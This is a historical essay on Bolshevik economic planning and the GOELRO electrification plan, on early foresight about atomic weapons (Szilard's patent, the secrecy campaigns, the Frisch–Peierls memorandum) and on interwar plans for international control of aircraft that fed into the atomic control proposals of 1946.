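It is harder to show that the Bolsheviks copied particular German policies. Larin said Germany's wartime companies were a model for the *glavki*, the boards that ran each branch of Soviet industry. But Germany had not nationalised its factories, while the Soviet government took over large ones in 1918 and, in 1920, all businesses with more than ten employees. It also seized grain from the peasants. By 1921 large-scale industry was producing about a fifth of what it had in 1913, though civil war and blockade caused much of the fall.

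These methods had already caused some problems in the war economies. When the tsar's government capped grain prices in 1916, some peasants sold less grain. In Germany, the army's drive for maximum output helped cause a breakdown of transport in the winter of 1916–17. The Bolsheviks were impressed by how much the German state controlled, and paid less attention to how badly parts of the system worked.

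### Ballod and the electrification plan

The first detailed long-term plan the Soviet government adopted was for electricity. In January 1920 Lenin read an article by Gleb Krzhizhanovsky, an electrical engineer and old Bolshevik, and called it "Magnificent". Within weeks the government set up a commission, known as GOELRO, under Krzhizhanovsky. More than 180 specialists worked for it, and in December they presented a plan of over 500 pages.

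Lenin (1921), in *Integrated Economic Plan*, defended the electrification plan against Communists who dismissed it as "electrofiction". The specialists had chosen sites for the first twenty steam stations and ten hydroelectric ones. They expected manufacturing to grow by 80 per cent in about ten years, and estimated that the work would take 370 million working days. They had calculated the leather needed for two pairs of shoes per person. The plan was about six billion gold roubles short, and the specialists hoped to cover the gap with foreign concessions and credit, although the Soviet government had refused to pay Russia's old debts.

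Lenin mentions Ballod in this article to show how much better GOELRO had done. He credits Ballod with "a scientific plan for the socialist reconstruction" of the German economy, but calls it "a lone-wolf effort" that was never carried out because Germany was capitalist. Lenin thought well enough of the book to suggest, in a letter about a pamphlet on electrifying France, asking someone to write "a brief 'Ballod'" for that country.

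This is good evidence of uptake, since the head of the government had read the book and treated it as a model of its kind, but it does not show that GOELRO's engineers used it. Ionesov and Folomeev state that Soviet leaders based the plan on Ballod's book, but they cite no document for this. Asschenfeldt and Trecker say only that the 1919 edition may have contributed to Lenin's enthusiasm for electricity. Gvozdetsky (2021), in *The Fate of the GOELRO Plan*, traces the plan to Russian work from before the revolution, especially that of the engineer Vasily Grinevetsky. Russian engineers had their own reasons to build regional power stations and Krzhizhanovsky had his own proposal, so the country would very probably have had an electrification plan without Ballod.

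Neurath and Barone seem to have mattered even less. Soviet planners came to work largely in physical quantities, as Neurath had recommended. They drew up a balance for each major product. If the planned uses of steel exceeded the expected supply, for example, they raised the output target or cut some of the uses. But they could have learned this from wartime rationing, and Krzhizhanovsky dismissed the German left's attempts at socialisation. Barone does not appear in Asschenfeldt and Trecker's account of what the Bolsheviks read.

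GOELRO's plan did influence later Soviet planning. The government created Gosplan, the state planning commission, in February 1921 and put Krzhizhanovsky in charge. Von Geldern, in *Electrification Campaign*, regards the electrification plan as a precursor of the five-year plans that began in 1928. The plan was less useful for running the country from month to month. In April 1921 Lenin returned a draft speech to Krzhizhanovsky with a letter complaining that it contained "too much about electrification, too little about current economic plans".

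### The cost of having no plan

Leopold thinks it dangerous to urge people to transform society while telling them not to waste time on what should come next, and he finds it "not implausible" that Marx's refusal to plan contributed to some of the disasters of the twentieth century. Ionesov and Folomeev hold that the Bolsheviks took power without any idea of how to build socialism, and that their failure discredited it, as Ballod had feared.

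The best evidence for this view is that the Bolsheviks, lacking a plan, borrowed institutions that governments had invented to fight a war. Asschenfeldt and Trecker argue that the Soviet economy favoured military needs until its end. Lange himself later called the centrally planned economies a "sui generis war economy".

However, the Bolsheviks did have access to a blueprint in Ballod's book, which was translated into Russian in 1906, eleven years before the revolution. They ignored some of its main features, such as compensation for owners. German socialists also had the book, and in late 1918 their new government appointed Ballod to a commission on socialisation, along with Kautsky and Hilferding. Most of the commission's members recommended public ownership of the coal mines, but the government left the mines privately owned. A detailed plan was therefore not enough to change policy in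 either country.

More debate before 1917 might have helped with narrower questions, such as how to get grain from peasants when there was little to sell them in return. The Bolsheviks seized grain until March 1921, when they switched to a fixed tax and let peasants sell what was left. A shortage of ideas cannot explain the last year of seizures, because Leon Trotsky had proposed a similar tax in February 1920 and the party's Central Committee had rejected it.

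Others doubt that any blueprint could have worked in Russia. Marx had expected the revolution to begin in a developed capitalist country, and the Hungarian philosopher Georg Lukács (1968) stressed that Russia was not one. Ballod had based his calculations on German industry and statistics. A government fighting a civil war would also have requisitioned food for its army whatever its economists had written.

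The claim is too strong, because GOELRO's specialists drew up their plan during the civil war and it survived the return of private trade in 1921. By Soviet figures, the country reached the plan's overall target for generating capacity in about 1931. But the rulers wanted power stations, and nothing in the plan limited what they could do. A plan that guaranteed peasants a fair price or gave workers control of their factories would have needed courts, rival parties or free unions to enforce it, and the Bolsheviks had suppressed or subordinated all of these by the early 1920s.

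What happened to Gosplan's own work supports this. Its economists prepared two versions of the First Five-Year Plan, one more cautious and one more ambitious. In 1929 the leadership under Joseph Stalin adopted the more ambitious version, then raised many of its targets. In 1930 the police arrested Vladimir Groman, who had helped develop Gosplan's methods, and a court convicted him of sabotage the following year.

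## Atomic weapons imagined before they could be built, 1901–1940

Scientists learned that atoms hold enormous amounts of energy about forty years before anyone could release it in a bomb. Laboratory experiments during those years tested some of what people wrote about the physics of such a bomb, but not what they wrote about its politics.

### Soddy, Wells and Nicolson

Frederick Soddy, an English chemist, began studying radioactivity with the physicist Ernest Rutherford in Montreal in 1901. Two years later he called the earth "a storehouse stuffed with explosives" that perhaps needed only a suitable detonator. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, credit him as the first to draw public attention to the dangers of the new science. He returned to the subject in lectures in Cambridge, London and Manchester, and around 1915 he estimated a pound of matter could release as much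 energy as 150 tons of dynamite.

Soddy was right that the energy was there, but his figure was too low. Splitting every atom in a pound of uranium-235, the explosive in the Hiroshima bomb, releases about as much energy as 8,000 tons of TNT. He also saw that there was no known way for the reaction to spread. Each part of a stick of dynamite sets off the next, but the break-up of one radioactive atom did not cause another to break up. He had no plan for controlling atomic energy beyond hoping that people would learn to live without war. Rutherford, who was more sceptical, said in 1916 that he hoped nobody would release the energy until people had learned to live in peace.

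The novelist H. G. Wells read Soddy's *The Interpretation of Radium* and acknowledged taking long passages from it. In Wells's *The World Set Free* (1914), a scientist learns to release atomic energy in 1933, and in a world war in 1956 airmen drop atomic bombs on the great cities by hand. The bombs contain an invented element, Carolinum, which keeps exploding for weeks, releasing half its remaining energy every seventeen days. Wells had sped up the radioactive decay that Soddy described. A real bomb releases its energy in about a millionth of a second, but Wells was right that the site would stay dangerous.

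Wells proposed control by a world government. In his story, the surviving rulers meet at Brissago in Switzerland, give up their sovereignty and form a government that takes charge of all the Carolinum. A Balkan king hides some bombs, and the government has to hunt for them. Wells saw that an international authority would need to find concealed weapons, but he did not explain why rulers would agree to such an authority. In a 1921 preface he admitted that he had imagined "a sort of epidemic of sanity", and that the real world had produced only a weak League of Nations. He thought far more of his predictions had failed than succeeded.

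Harold Nicolson, a former British diplomat, was more interested in how a cabinet would behave. His comic novel *Public Faces* (1932) is set in 1939, when Britain alone has a rare mineral from an island in the Persian Gulf and has used it to make rocket aircraft and atomic bombs. A test bomb in the Atlantic raises a wave that drowns thousands on the American coast, and the British government then uses its lead to press other countries to disarm. Nicolson's main mistake was to let one country own the essential ore. Low-grade uranium ore is common, but James Byrnes, soon to be US secretary of state, repeated the mistake in 1945 when he said he had heard from the general in charge of the bomb project that Russia had no uranium.

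### How a chain reaction grows

Leo Szilard, the Hungarian physicist who told Byrnes that Russia very probably had low-grade ore, had read Wells's novel in Berlin in 1932. He recalled in *Reminiscences* (1968) that the book made a great impression on him but that he took it as fiction. He left Germany soon after Hitler came to power. In London in September 1933, he read that Rutherford had dismissed talk of industrial atomic energy as "moonshine", and while crossing Southampton Row he thought of a way to prove him wrong.

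Szilard's idea depended on neutrons, particles that the physicist James Chadwick had identified the year before. They have no electric charge, so an atomic nucleus does not repel them. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, the reaction could sustain itself. Szilard gave two accounts of how he had the idea, with different dates. The historian Lisa Jardine, in *A Point of View*, prefers the one in which he thought about the problem for weeks and solved it in early October.

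Suppose one nucleus splits and its neutrons split two more. Those two cause four more splits, the four cause eight, and the tenth doubling produces 1,024. By the eightieth doubling, the total number of splits is about 2.4 million billion billion, nearly the number of atoms in a kilogram of uranium-235. In a bomb, each doubling takes roughly a hundred-millionth of a second, so all eighty take less than a millionth of a second, and half the energy comes from the last one.

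The reaction dies out if too many neutrons escape or are absorbed by other atoms. If each split causes 0.9 more on average, 1,000 splits lead to 900, then 810, and about five after fifty steps. A small lump of material loses a large share of its neutrons through its surface. The critical mass is the smallest amount that keeps enough of them for the reaction to continue.

### The patent of 1934

Szilard applied for a patent on the chain reaction in the spring of 1934 without knowing which element would produce one. He first suspected beryllium, because an error in the published mass of helium made beryllium look unstable. He then wanted to test all 92 elements and asked Chaim Weizmann, a chemist and the leader of the Zionist movement, for £2,000. Weizmann tried to raise the money but failed.

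British law allowed an inventor to keep a patent secret only by assigning it to the government, so Szilard gave his to the Admiralty. He later said he knew what publication would mean "because I had read H. G. Wells". This is the best evidence that anyone involved with the bomb made use of Wells's novel, although he said this some twenty-five years after the event.

Bernstein (1987), in *Leo Szilard*, accepts that Szilard wanted to keep the idea from Hitler's scientists. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, argues in a 2014 interview with the researcher Katja Grace (*Interview with Alex Wellerstein*) that Szilard was mainly trying to interest the British military and get money for experiments. The two motives are compatible. Szilard certainly cared about secrecy by 1935, when he proposed to the head of physics at Oxford that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two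 other countries should share dangerous results only among themselves.

Grace published her own study in 2015, asking whether Szilard's foresight had reduced the danger from nuclear weapons. According to *New report*, a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which released the study, she could not determine whether the patent was meant to keep nuclear technology secret or to win the military's attention, but she found that it did neither.

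British physicists had good reason to ignore Szilard. Wellerstein points out that his patent assumed a nuclear process nobody had observed and included hypothetical particles and reactions that do not work. He calls Szilard "half-crank and half-visionary". By 1938 Szilard had given up on the idea himself, and on 21 December he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. That month in Berlin, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that neutrons can split uranium, a process physicists soon named fission. Szilard heard the news in January and telegraphed the Admiralty to cancel his letter.

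Szilard's five-year lead was worth very little by the time fission was discovered. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, notes that the Soviet physicist Lev Landau independently thought of a neutron chain reaction in 1934. Once they knew about fission, Enrico Fermi in New York, Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris and Robert Oppenheimer in California all saw the possibility within about a week. Szilard spent roughly that week in bed with a cold. Still, his years of thinking left him readier than anyone else to act, and he was almost alone in treating secrecy as urgent.

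### The attempt to stop publication

Szilard asked Fermi, an Italian refugee at Columbia University, to keep quiet about chain reactions. Fermi answered "Nuts!" He thought a chain reaction was only a remote possibility. When their colleague Isidor Rabi asked what he meant by remote, Fermi said ten per cent, and Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote if it is the chance of dying. Fermi thought caution meant playing down the danger, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

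On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Joliot-Curie that physicists might need to withhold their results, and that he would cable if they agreed on anything. He then borrowed $2,000 to rent a gram of radium. On 3 March he and Walter Zinn bombarded uranium with neutrons and found that it gave off new neutrons. Fermi's group found the same. The two groups sent papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. A few days later Szilard and Edward Teller outvoted Fermi and had the journal hold the papers back.

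By then Joliot-Curie's team had published the same discovery in *Nature*. It had not yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which would show whether a chain reaction was likely, so Szilard's friends tried again. In a telegram on 31 March they proposed that physicists keep sending papers to journals, which would record who was first but delay printing. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the results privately. Leading British physicists promised support, a rival group in Washington agreed to hold back future papers, and the Danish physicist Niels Bohr cooperated despite his doubts.

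Joliot-Curie refused to withhold publication. In *Scientists with a secret*, Weart reconstructs his reasons from letters and interviews. Szilard's promised cable came two months late. Meanwhile, Fermi had written to Paris about his own fission work without mentioning secrecy, and a press report wrongly suggested that Americans had already published. Joliot-Curie also believed in open science, expected power stations long before bombs, and needed to publish first to get money for his research. On 22 April, *Nature* printed his team's estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but either is enough for a chain reaction.

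In response, the British physicist George Thomson soon decided to warn his government, and German scientists wrote two separate letters to theirs. Weart concludes that the campaign came "within an inch of success" and then failed disastrously. Success would probably have gained months rather than years, since Hahn had already published the discovery of fission and several people had seen what might follow.

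A second campaign to withhold fission research was more successful. In 1940 Szilard withheld his long paper on reactors and persuaded others to do the same. That June, Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, arranged for journals to send him every paper on fission before printing it, and within weeks American physicists were censoring themselves without any government order. Ord's comparison of the wartime programmes shows how other countries fared with the same problems.

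| What American physicists withheld in 1940 | What happened elsewhere |
|---|---|
| Fermi's measurement that graphite absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor | British and German scientists measured it wrongly. The Americans later corrected the British. The Germans chose heavy water, which was very scarce. Soviet physicists published a correct value in 1940. |
| Louis Turner's idea that a reactor would produce a new element (plutonium) that could also undergo fission | German scientists had the idea by July 1940 and British ones by early 1941. The Soviet Union learned it from spies in 1943. |
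| Szilard's calculations for a reactor of uranium and graphite | German scientists first tried the best layout, a lattice of uranium lumps, in February 1945. Soviet scientists found it in 1943, after spies had told them that reactors could run on natural uranium. |

Graphite is the best case for the value of secrecy. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. But the Soviet paper appeared in the *Physical Review* as well, and Ord finds no sign that the countries that needed it noticed. A paper by Fermi, who had won the Nobel Prize in 1938, would have been harder to miss. Grace concludes that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project, on average across the ways events might have gone. She adds that this may have made little difference, because the Germans fell far behind for unrelated reasons.

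Secrecy also caused problems. Soviet physicists guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb when well-known names vanished from the journals. Szilard complained that the chemist Harold Urey, who was studying how to separate uranium-235, was under orders not to discuss it with him or Fermi. Szilard believed that, as a result, no American physicist could tell the government that a bomb was practical.

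### The letter to Roosevelt

In July 1939 Szilard and his friend Eugene Wigner began to worry that Germany would buy uranium from the Belgian Congo. Albert Einstein knew the Belgian queen, so they drove to his holiday cabin on Long Island to ask him to write to her. Alexander Sachs, an economist with access to the White House, persuaded Szilard that the letter should go to President Franklin Roosevelt instead. Einstein signed a letter dated 2 August warning that Germany might build "extremely powerful bombs of a new type", and Sachs delivered it in October.

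Roosevelt appointed a committee on uranium under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards. At its first meeting, on 21 October, Szilard asked for about $2,000 to buy graphite, or perhaps $6,000 if later experiments were included. The army's representative replied that wars are won by troops' morale rather than weapons. Wigner said that in that case someone should look again at the army's budget, and the officer gave way. The money did not arrive until the spring of 1940. Szilard noted with amazement that nobody in the United States did any experiments on a chain reaction in natural uranium from the end of June 1939 until then.

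Physics World's *Leo Szilard* gives the usual account, that the letter eventually led to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb. Wellerstein doubts this and thinks a similar committee would have formed anyway, since the Naval Research Laboratory was already looking into uranium. By about 1941 American officials had concluded that reactors were probably feasible but that bombs were too difficult to be worth the effort.

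A British report changed their minds. It reached Briggs in 1941, and he filed it away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew over to find out why nobody had answered, and told the physicist Ernest Lawrence and others what it contained. Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research, then took control of the work and pushed for full production. According to Ord, the American programme spent about $15 million in the three years before September 1942 and $1.8 billion in the three years after.

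Grace likewise found that Briggs's committee does not appear to have caused the later acceleration. The letter may still have helped the programme, since Wellerstein allows that the committee kept several scientists on uranium who might have gone to other war work. It may also have done some harm, because the British report might have reached Bush sooner if Briggs had not been in charge.

### The Frisch–Peierls memorandum

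The British report grew out of a memorandum that two refugees wrote in Birmingham in March 1940. Otto Frisch was an Austrian physicist who had helped explain fission. He had first come to Britain in 1933 on a grant from the Academic Assistance Council, a body for refugee scholars that Szilard had helped set up. Rudolf Peierls, from Berlin, had published a formula for critical mass in 1939 but had not put numbers into it.

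Most physicists at the time pictured a bomb as several tons of ordinary uranium, which no aircraft could carry. Only 0.7 per cent of uranium is uranium-235, the kind that splits most easily. Frisch asked Peierls what would happen with pure uranium-235, and they calculated a critical mass of about 600 grams. Reed (2025), in *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, gives the modern value as about 46 kilograms, more than seventy times as much. Frisch and Peierls had overestimated how readily neutrons split the nucleus. Their mistake made a bomb look much cheaper to build than it was, which must have helped their case.

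Frisch and Peierls, in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, said they did not feel competent to discuss strategy, and then did so with great foresight:

- No shelter could protect large numbers of people, so the best reply to a German bomb would be the threat of a similar one.
- Britain should therefore start production as soon as possible, even if it never meant to attack with the bomb.
- Wind would spread radioactive material and kill many civilians, which "may make it unsuitable as a weapon for use by this country".
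- Squads in lead-plated vehicles would have to measure the radiation and keep people out.
- Britain should look for signs of a German project, such as purchases of uranium, and keep the memorandum secret.

In their 1940 memorandum, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls underestimated the effort required to build an atomic bomb. They expected that separating enough uranium would take several months at best, but the Manhattan Project needed years and spent about 60 per cent of its budget on this step. Frisch and Peierls proposed no treaty or international body and relied on deterrence alone to prevent a German attack.

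The memorandum led to action at once, unlike Szilard's patent. Oliphant passed it to Henry Tizard, the government's adviser on air warfare, who asked George Thomson to form a committee. Frisch and Peierls could not join because they were refugees, but Thomson used them as consultants. The committee, code-named MAUD, produced the 1941 report that Briggs filed away.

The memorandum probably also changed what happened, because its central idea was harder to rediscover than the chain reaction. A bomb needs fast neutrons, because with slow ones the heat pushes the uranium apart before much of it has split. According to Ord, the Americans overlooked this for two years, until the British told them, and the Germans seem never to have considered a fast-neutron bomb. Soviet physicists worked it out, so someone else in Britain might have eventually. But the Americans tested their first bomb in July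 1945 and Japan surrendered in August, so if the British had reached their conclusion a year later, the war would probably have ended without atomic weapons.

### Restraint or speed

Soddy and Wells hoped that fear of atomic war would make people give up war, but there is no evidence that it persuaded any government before 1945. The warnings physicists gave in 1939 and 1940 had more effect, and on balance they hastened the bomb. The physicists feared Germany in particular, and no international authority could inspect its laboratories, so the only protection they could suggest was to build the weapon first.

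Szilard campaigned for secrecy to restrain only Germany. He wanted American research to go faster, and in the spring of 1940 he and Einstein told the government that unless it took action, he would release his own unpublished paper.

The fear was reasonable given what these scientists knew. Germany had started a secret project in April 1939 and had excellent physicists, but it never committed anything like the resources a bomb required. Frisch and Peierls had suggested ways to check on the German programme, and Ord finds it surprising that the British and Americans spied on it so little for most of the war. Better information might have removed the main reason for hurrying, though by then the Allied project had its own momentum and Japan was a second enemy.

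By the spring of 1945 Germany was nearly beaten, and Szilard began to ask what the bomb was now for. In a memorandum for Roosevelt, he warned of an arms race with the Soviet Union and called for international controls, but Roosevelt died before Szilard could deliver it. In July he and sixty-nine colleagues signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless the surrender terms had been made public in detail and Japan had refused them. The army held the petition until 1 August, and it never reached Truman.

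## From control of aircraft to control of atomic energy, 1920–1957

Campaigners in Britain and France had spent more than a decade on plans for international control of aircraft when Leo Szilard called for similar controls on atomic weapons in the spring of 1945. International control means placing a dangerous technology under an international body that owns, licenses or inspects it. No government gave up its aircraft to such a body, but several people who had wanted this turned to the control of atomic energy after Hiroshima.

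### Airliners that could become bombers

Brigadier-General P. R. C. Groves, who had represented Britain on aviation at the League of Nations, warned in *The Times* in March 1922 that the next war would begin with thousands of bombers attacking cities with explosives, fire and poison gas. People came to call this the knock-out blow. Stanley Baldwin, a former prime minister, told Parliament in November 1932 that "the bomber will always get through". Holman (2009), in *World police for world peace*, notes that, in a less famous part of the speech, Baldwin spoke favourably, though without much hope, of abolishing air forces and putting civil aviation under international control.

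Abolishing air forces alone would not have been enough, because airlines could convert their aircraft into bombers. Suppose one country has 1,000 bombers and 100 airliners, and its neighbour has 1,000 bombers and 20 airliners. If both convert their airliners, their fleets are nearly equal, at 1,100 and 1,020 bombers. If both first scrap their existing bombers, the converted airliners give the first country a lead of five to one. Groves saw this in 1922 and wanted the government to subsidise British airlines so that they could supply a bomber fleet in wartime. Supporters of the League concluded instead that an international body had to control the airlines too.

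Several governments, including those of France and Spain, brought plans to the disarmament conference that opened in Geneva in 1932. According to *Technological Internationalism*, by the historian Waqar Zaidi (2021), the proposals of this period asked countries to hand over their bombers and large airliners to the League of Nations and keep only light aircraft. The League would run its own airline and air force.

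In 1934 Philip Noel Baker, a British scholar of international relations, drew up a detailed plan for an international air force. It would have about 1,000 aircraft and cost £20 million a year, a fifth of what European countries were spending on their own air forces. Its bases would be in smaller countries such as Sweden, where no powerful government could seize them, and its chief of staff would also come from a small country. Detachments at aerodromes across Europe would watch for airlines converting their aircraft into bombers. Noel Baker wanted fighters rather than bombers, since the force would face only these makeshift bombers and could destroy the aerodromes they flew from.

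A committee with the editor Jonathan Griffin as its secretary designed the airline and called it World Airways. The company would own every civil aircraft and aerodrome in the world and could license private firms to run minor routes. No country could supply more than a tenth of the company's staff. The public would buy shares at post offices, and the company could not insure its property against war, so ordinary investors everywhere would lose money if a war broke out.

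Critics found serious faults in these plans. J. M. Spaight, a lawyer at the Air Ministry, thought no country would let the League decide when it went to war, so Europe would have to form a federation before it could have a common air force. The pacifist Helena Swanwick argued that a country expecting the League to rule against it might attack first. George Orwell later made the same complaint about H. G. Wells's proposal for world control of the air: "The whole question is how we are to get it."

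Nobody at Geneva found a way to reach agreement on international control of aircraft. Britain wanted to go on bombing rebels in its empire, and Germany walked out in October 1933. By 1937 L. E. O. Charlton, a retired air commodore who still favoured an international air force, assumed that Germany and Italy would stay outside it and that the force would need about 3,000 aircraft.

The Second World War revived the idea. Allied planners included an air force in their 1944 design for the United Nations, and under Article 45 of the UN Charter, members are still supposed to keep air units ready for joint action. According to Zaidi's book *Technological Internationalism and World Order* (2021), the force was never formed. At a conference in Chicago in November 1944, Australia and New Zealand proposed, without success, a world authority that would own the aircraft on the main international civil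 routes. The Southland Times' *Control of Civil Aviation* (1944), a New Zealand editorial, admitted that such idealistic proposals came from countries with little air power, which had the most to gain. The United States, which had the strongest airlines, wanted as little regulation as possible.

The campaigners also overestimated the danger of bombing. German bombing killed more than 40,000 British civilians in 1940 and 1941, far fewer than the millions some writers had expected, and Britain did not surrender. But the campaigners correctly saw that a country can turn peaceful equipment into weapons, a problem that returned with atomic energy. Zaidi argues that the aeroplane and bombing "laid the foundation for internationalist responses to the atomic bomb".

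### Proposals made in secret, 1944–1945

Niels Bohr escaped from Denmark in 1943 and became a consultant to the Allied bomb project. He met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt in August, and urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and start negotiating over its control. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), Bohr predicted an arms race in his memorandum for Roosevelt and asked for a full exchange of scientific information, but gave no details about inspection, raw materials or what should happen to existing factories. Churchill thought Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes". Bohr believed he had made an impression on Roosevelt, but Roosevelt mainly concluded that Bohr might be a security risk.

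In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and the chemist James Conant sent a memorandum to Henry Stimson, the secretary of war. They estimated that another country could catch up within four years and warned that secrecy could lead to an arms race. They wanted to share the science with every country, keep the manufacturing and military details secret, and have an international organisation carry out inspections. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, just under five years later.

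A committee of scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory wrote the Franck Report in June 1945. James Franck, a German refugee and Nobel laureate, was the chairman, and Szilard was a member. The Franck Report recommended demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before using it on a city, because a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed for an international agreement on atomic weapons. The committee thought promises would be worthless without controls, and suggested two. Governments could ration uranium ore so that nobody had enough for a bomb, or let countries use as much as they liked and keep exact accounts of what happened to every pound. The government's scientific advisers, including Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, saw no acceptable alternative to using the bomb in the war.

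These proposals had very short lead times. Bohr spoke to Churchill less than fifteen months before Hiroshima, and Franck's committee finished its report eight weeks before it. The detailed plans of 1946 came after Hiroshima but before the Soviet bomb and the arms race. The aviation plans had a longer lead, but they were not written with atomic energy in mind.

Secrecy was the main reason for the late start. Until August 1945, only people inside the project could discuss what to do about the bomb, and the project's security rules kept many of them from discussing it with each other. When Stimson proposed an agreement with the Soviet Union to the cabinet that September, some members thought he wanted to give the Russians the bomb.

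Secrecy continued to distort the debate after Hiroshima. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, usually said the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. His confidence rested partly on a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium, so outsiders could not examine his reasons, and many people assumed he knew best. Even military planners did not know how many bombs the United States had. A January 1946 plan called for 196 when the country had only a handful. President Harry Truman was shocked to learn in 1947 how few there were.

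### The plans of 1946

In November 1945 Bush proposed reaching control in stages. Countries would first exchange basic science, then accept inspections while gradually sharing information about raw materials and factories. Finally, the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses. That month Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada called for a UN commission on atomic energy. Stalin agreed in December, and the General Assembly created the commission in January 1946.

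Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, chaired the committee that prepared the American position. The committee asked David Lilienthal, who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, to lead a group of consultants. Oppenheimer taught the other consultants the physics and wrote much of the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, which the group finished in March 1946.

The consultants thought inspectors could not police a treaty that only banned bombs. If every country could enrich uranium and separate plutonium for its own power stations, inspectors would have to follow every kilogram and guess what each government intended to do with it. The consultants therefore divided atomic work into dangerous and safe activities, and proposed that an Atomic Development Authority do all the dangerous work. It would own the uranium mines and the plants that made bomb material. Any government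 that ran such a plant would be breaking the agreement, whatever reason it gave, so inspectors would only have to find the plant.

The authority would spread its plants across several countries. If one country seized those on its territory, others would have plants of their own nearby and time to respond. Governments and companies could run the safe activities, including power stations, under licence. The authority would supply them with "denatured" fuel, mixed with another isotope of the same element that would supposedly make it useless for bombs.

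Denaturing was a mistake, because a country with an enrichment plant could undo the process for uranium, and nobody found a reliable way to spoil plutonium. The consultants had admitted that a country might reverse denaturing with enough effort, but they still relied on it to separate safe work from dangerous work. Other scientists attacked the idea within weeks of the report's publication. They could give useful criticism so quickly because the consultants had published their reasoning.

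Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants and changed their plan. When he addressed the UN commission on 14 June 1946, he demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators and said that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to veto the punishment. He wanted a survey of each country's raw materials as a first step, and he left more of the mining to private companies.

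Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, presented a very different plan five days later. Countries would promise never to make or use atomic weapons and would destroy all existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violations under its own laws. Two UN committees would arrange scientific exchange and oversee the agreement, but they would answer to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union would keep its veto.

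### What the atomic plans owed to aviation

Comparing the mechanisms gives Zaidi's thesis some support.

| | Aircraft plans of the 1930s | Acheson–Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | League or world company owns large aircraft | Authority owns mines and dangerous plants | Authority owns or manages dangerous plants, companies do more of the mining | Countries keep their mines and plants |
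| Licensing | Private firms run minor air routes | Countries and firms run power stations | Countries and firms run most other work | None |
| Inspection | Detachments watch aerodromes for conversions | Inspectors look for unlicensed plants | Inspection begins with a survey of raw materials | A UN committee oversees the treaty, by methods left open |
| Enforcement | International air force | Plants spread among countries, so that others can respond | Punishment without a veto | National courts, with a veto in the Security Council |

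The aviation campaigners and Lilienthal's consultants both wanted an international body to own the equipment because they doubted that inspection alone could separate peaceful from military use. But this reasoning follows from the problem itself, so the two groups could have reached it independently. For enforcement, most of the aviation campaigners wanted an international air force, while the Acheson–Lilienthal Report relied mainly on early warning.

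Particular people and organisations provide better evidence. Clement Attlee wrote a pamphlet on an international police force in 1934 for the New Commonwealth, a society that campaigned for one. He led the Labour Party in 1935, when its manifesto proposed abolishing national air forces and creating an international one. As prime minister in 1945, he joined Truman in calling for the UN commission. Zaidi documents that in the United States, the historian James Shotwell and the campaigner Clark Eichelberger worked first for an international air force and then for the control of atomic energy. Shotwell chaired a committee that drafted its own atomic convention. Lilienthal knew of this draft, but that does not show he used it.

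Zaidi's chapter on Britain, *A Blessing in Disguise* (2021), argues that older groups such as the New Commonwealth did more to spread the idea of international control there than atomic scientists, whom historians have usually credited. *A Battle for Atomic Internationalism* (Zaidi, 2021) argues that rival groups of activists fought over the issue in the United States.

Interest in controlling aircraft did not always extend to controlling atomic energy. Churchill wrote in 1929 that air power should have been reserved for the League, and in 1936 he became president of the New Commonwealth's British section. But in 1944 he rejected Bohr's appeal and hoped the bomb would help Britain and America dominate world affairs. Attlee himself decided in January 1947 that Britain should build a bomb.

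The thesis is therefore convincing for the campaigners but much less so for the people who wrote the American plan. Lilienthal's consultants were a public administrator, a physicist and three businessmen, none of them known for campaigning about aircraft. The interwar movement probably gave international control a ready audience in 1945, and without it governments might have found the idea too strange to consider. But the bomb had frightened many people who had never heard of World Airways, and Bush and Conant had proposed inspection without any public pressure.

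### Why the negotiations failed

The UN commission approved a report based on the Baruch Plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Because the Soviet Union could block the report with a veto in the Security Council, its abstention amounted to a rejection.

Zaidi and Dafoe think the failure had more than enough causes. One was the order of concessions. Under the Baruch Plan, the Soviet Union would reveal its uranium deposits at the start, while the United States would keep its bombs until near the end. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, told Truman in July 1946 that the Russians had only two cards, their uranium and the secrecy of their research, and that America was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game. Gromyko's plan had the same fault in reverse, because the United States would destroy its bombs within three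 months with no proven way to check that nobody was building new ones.

Inspection was also a problem. To reassure Washington, inspectors would have needed enough freedom to find a hidden Soviet factory, but they would then also have learned where to bomb it. Stalin had some reason to worry about this, since several American generals favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it had atomic weapons.

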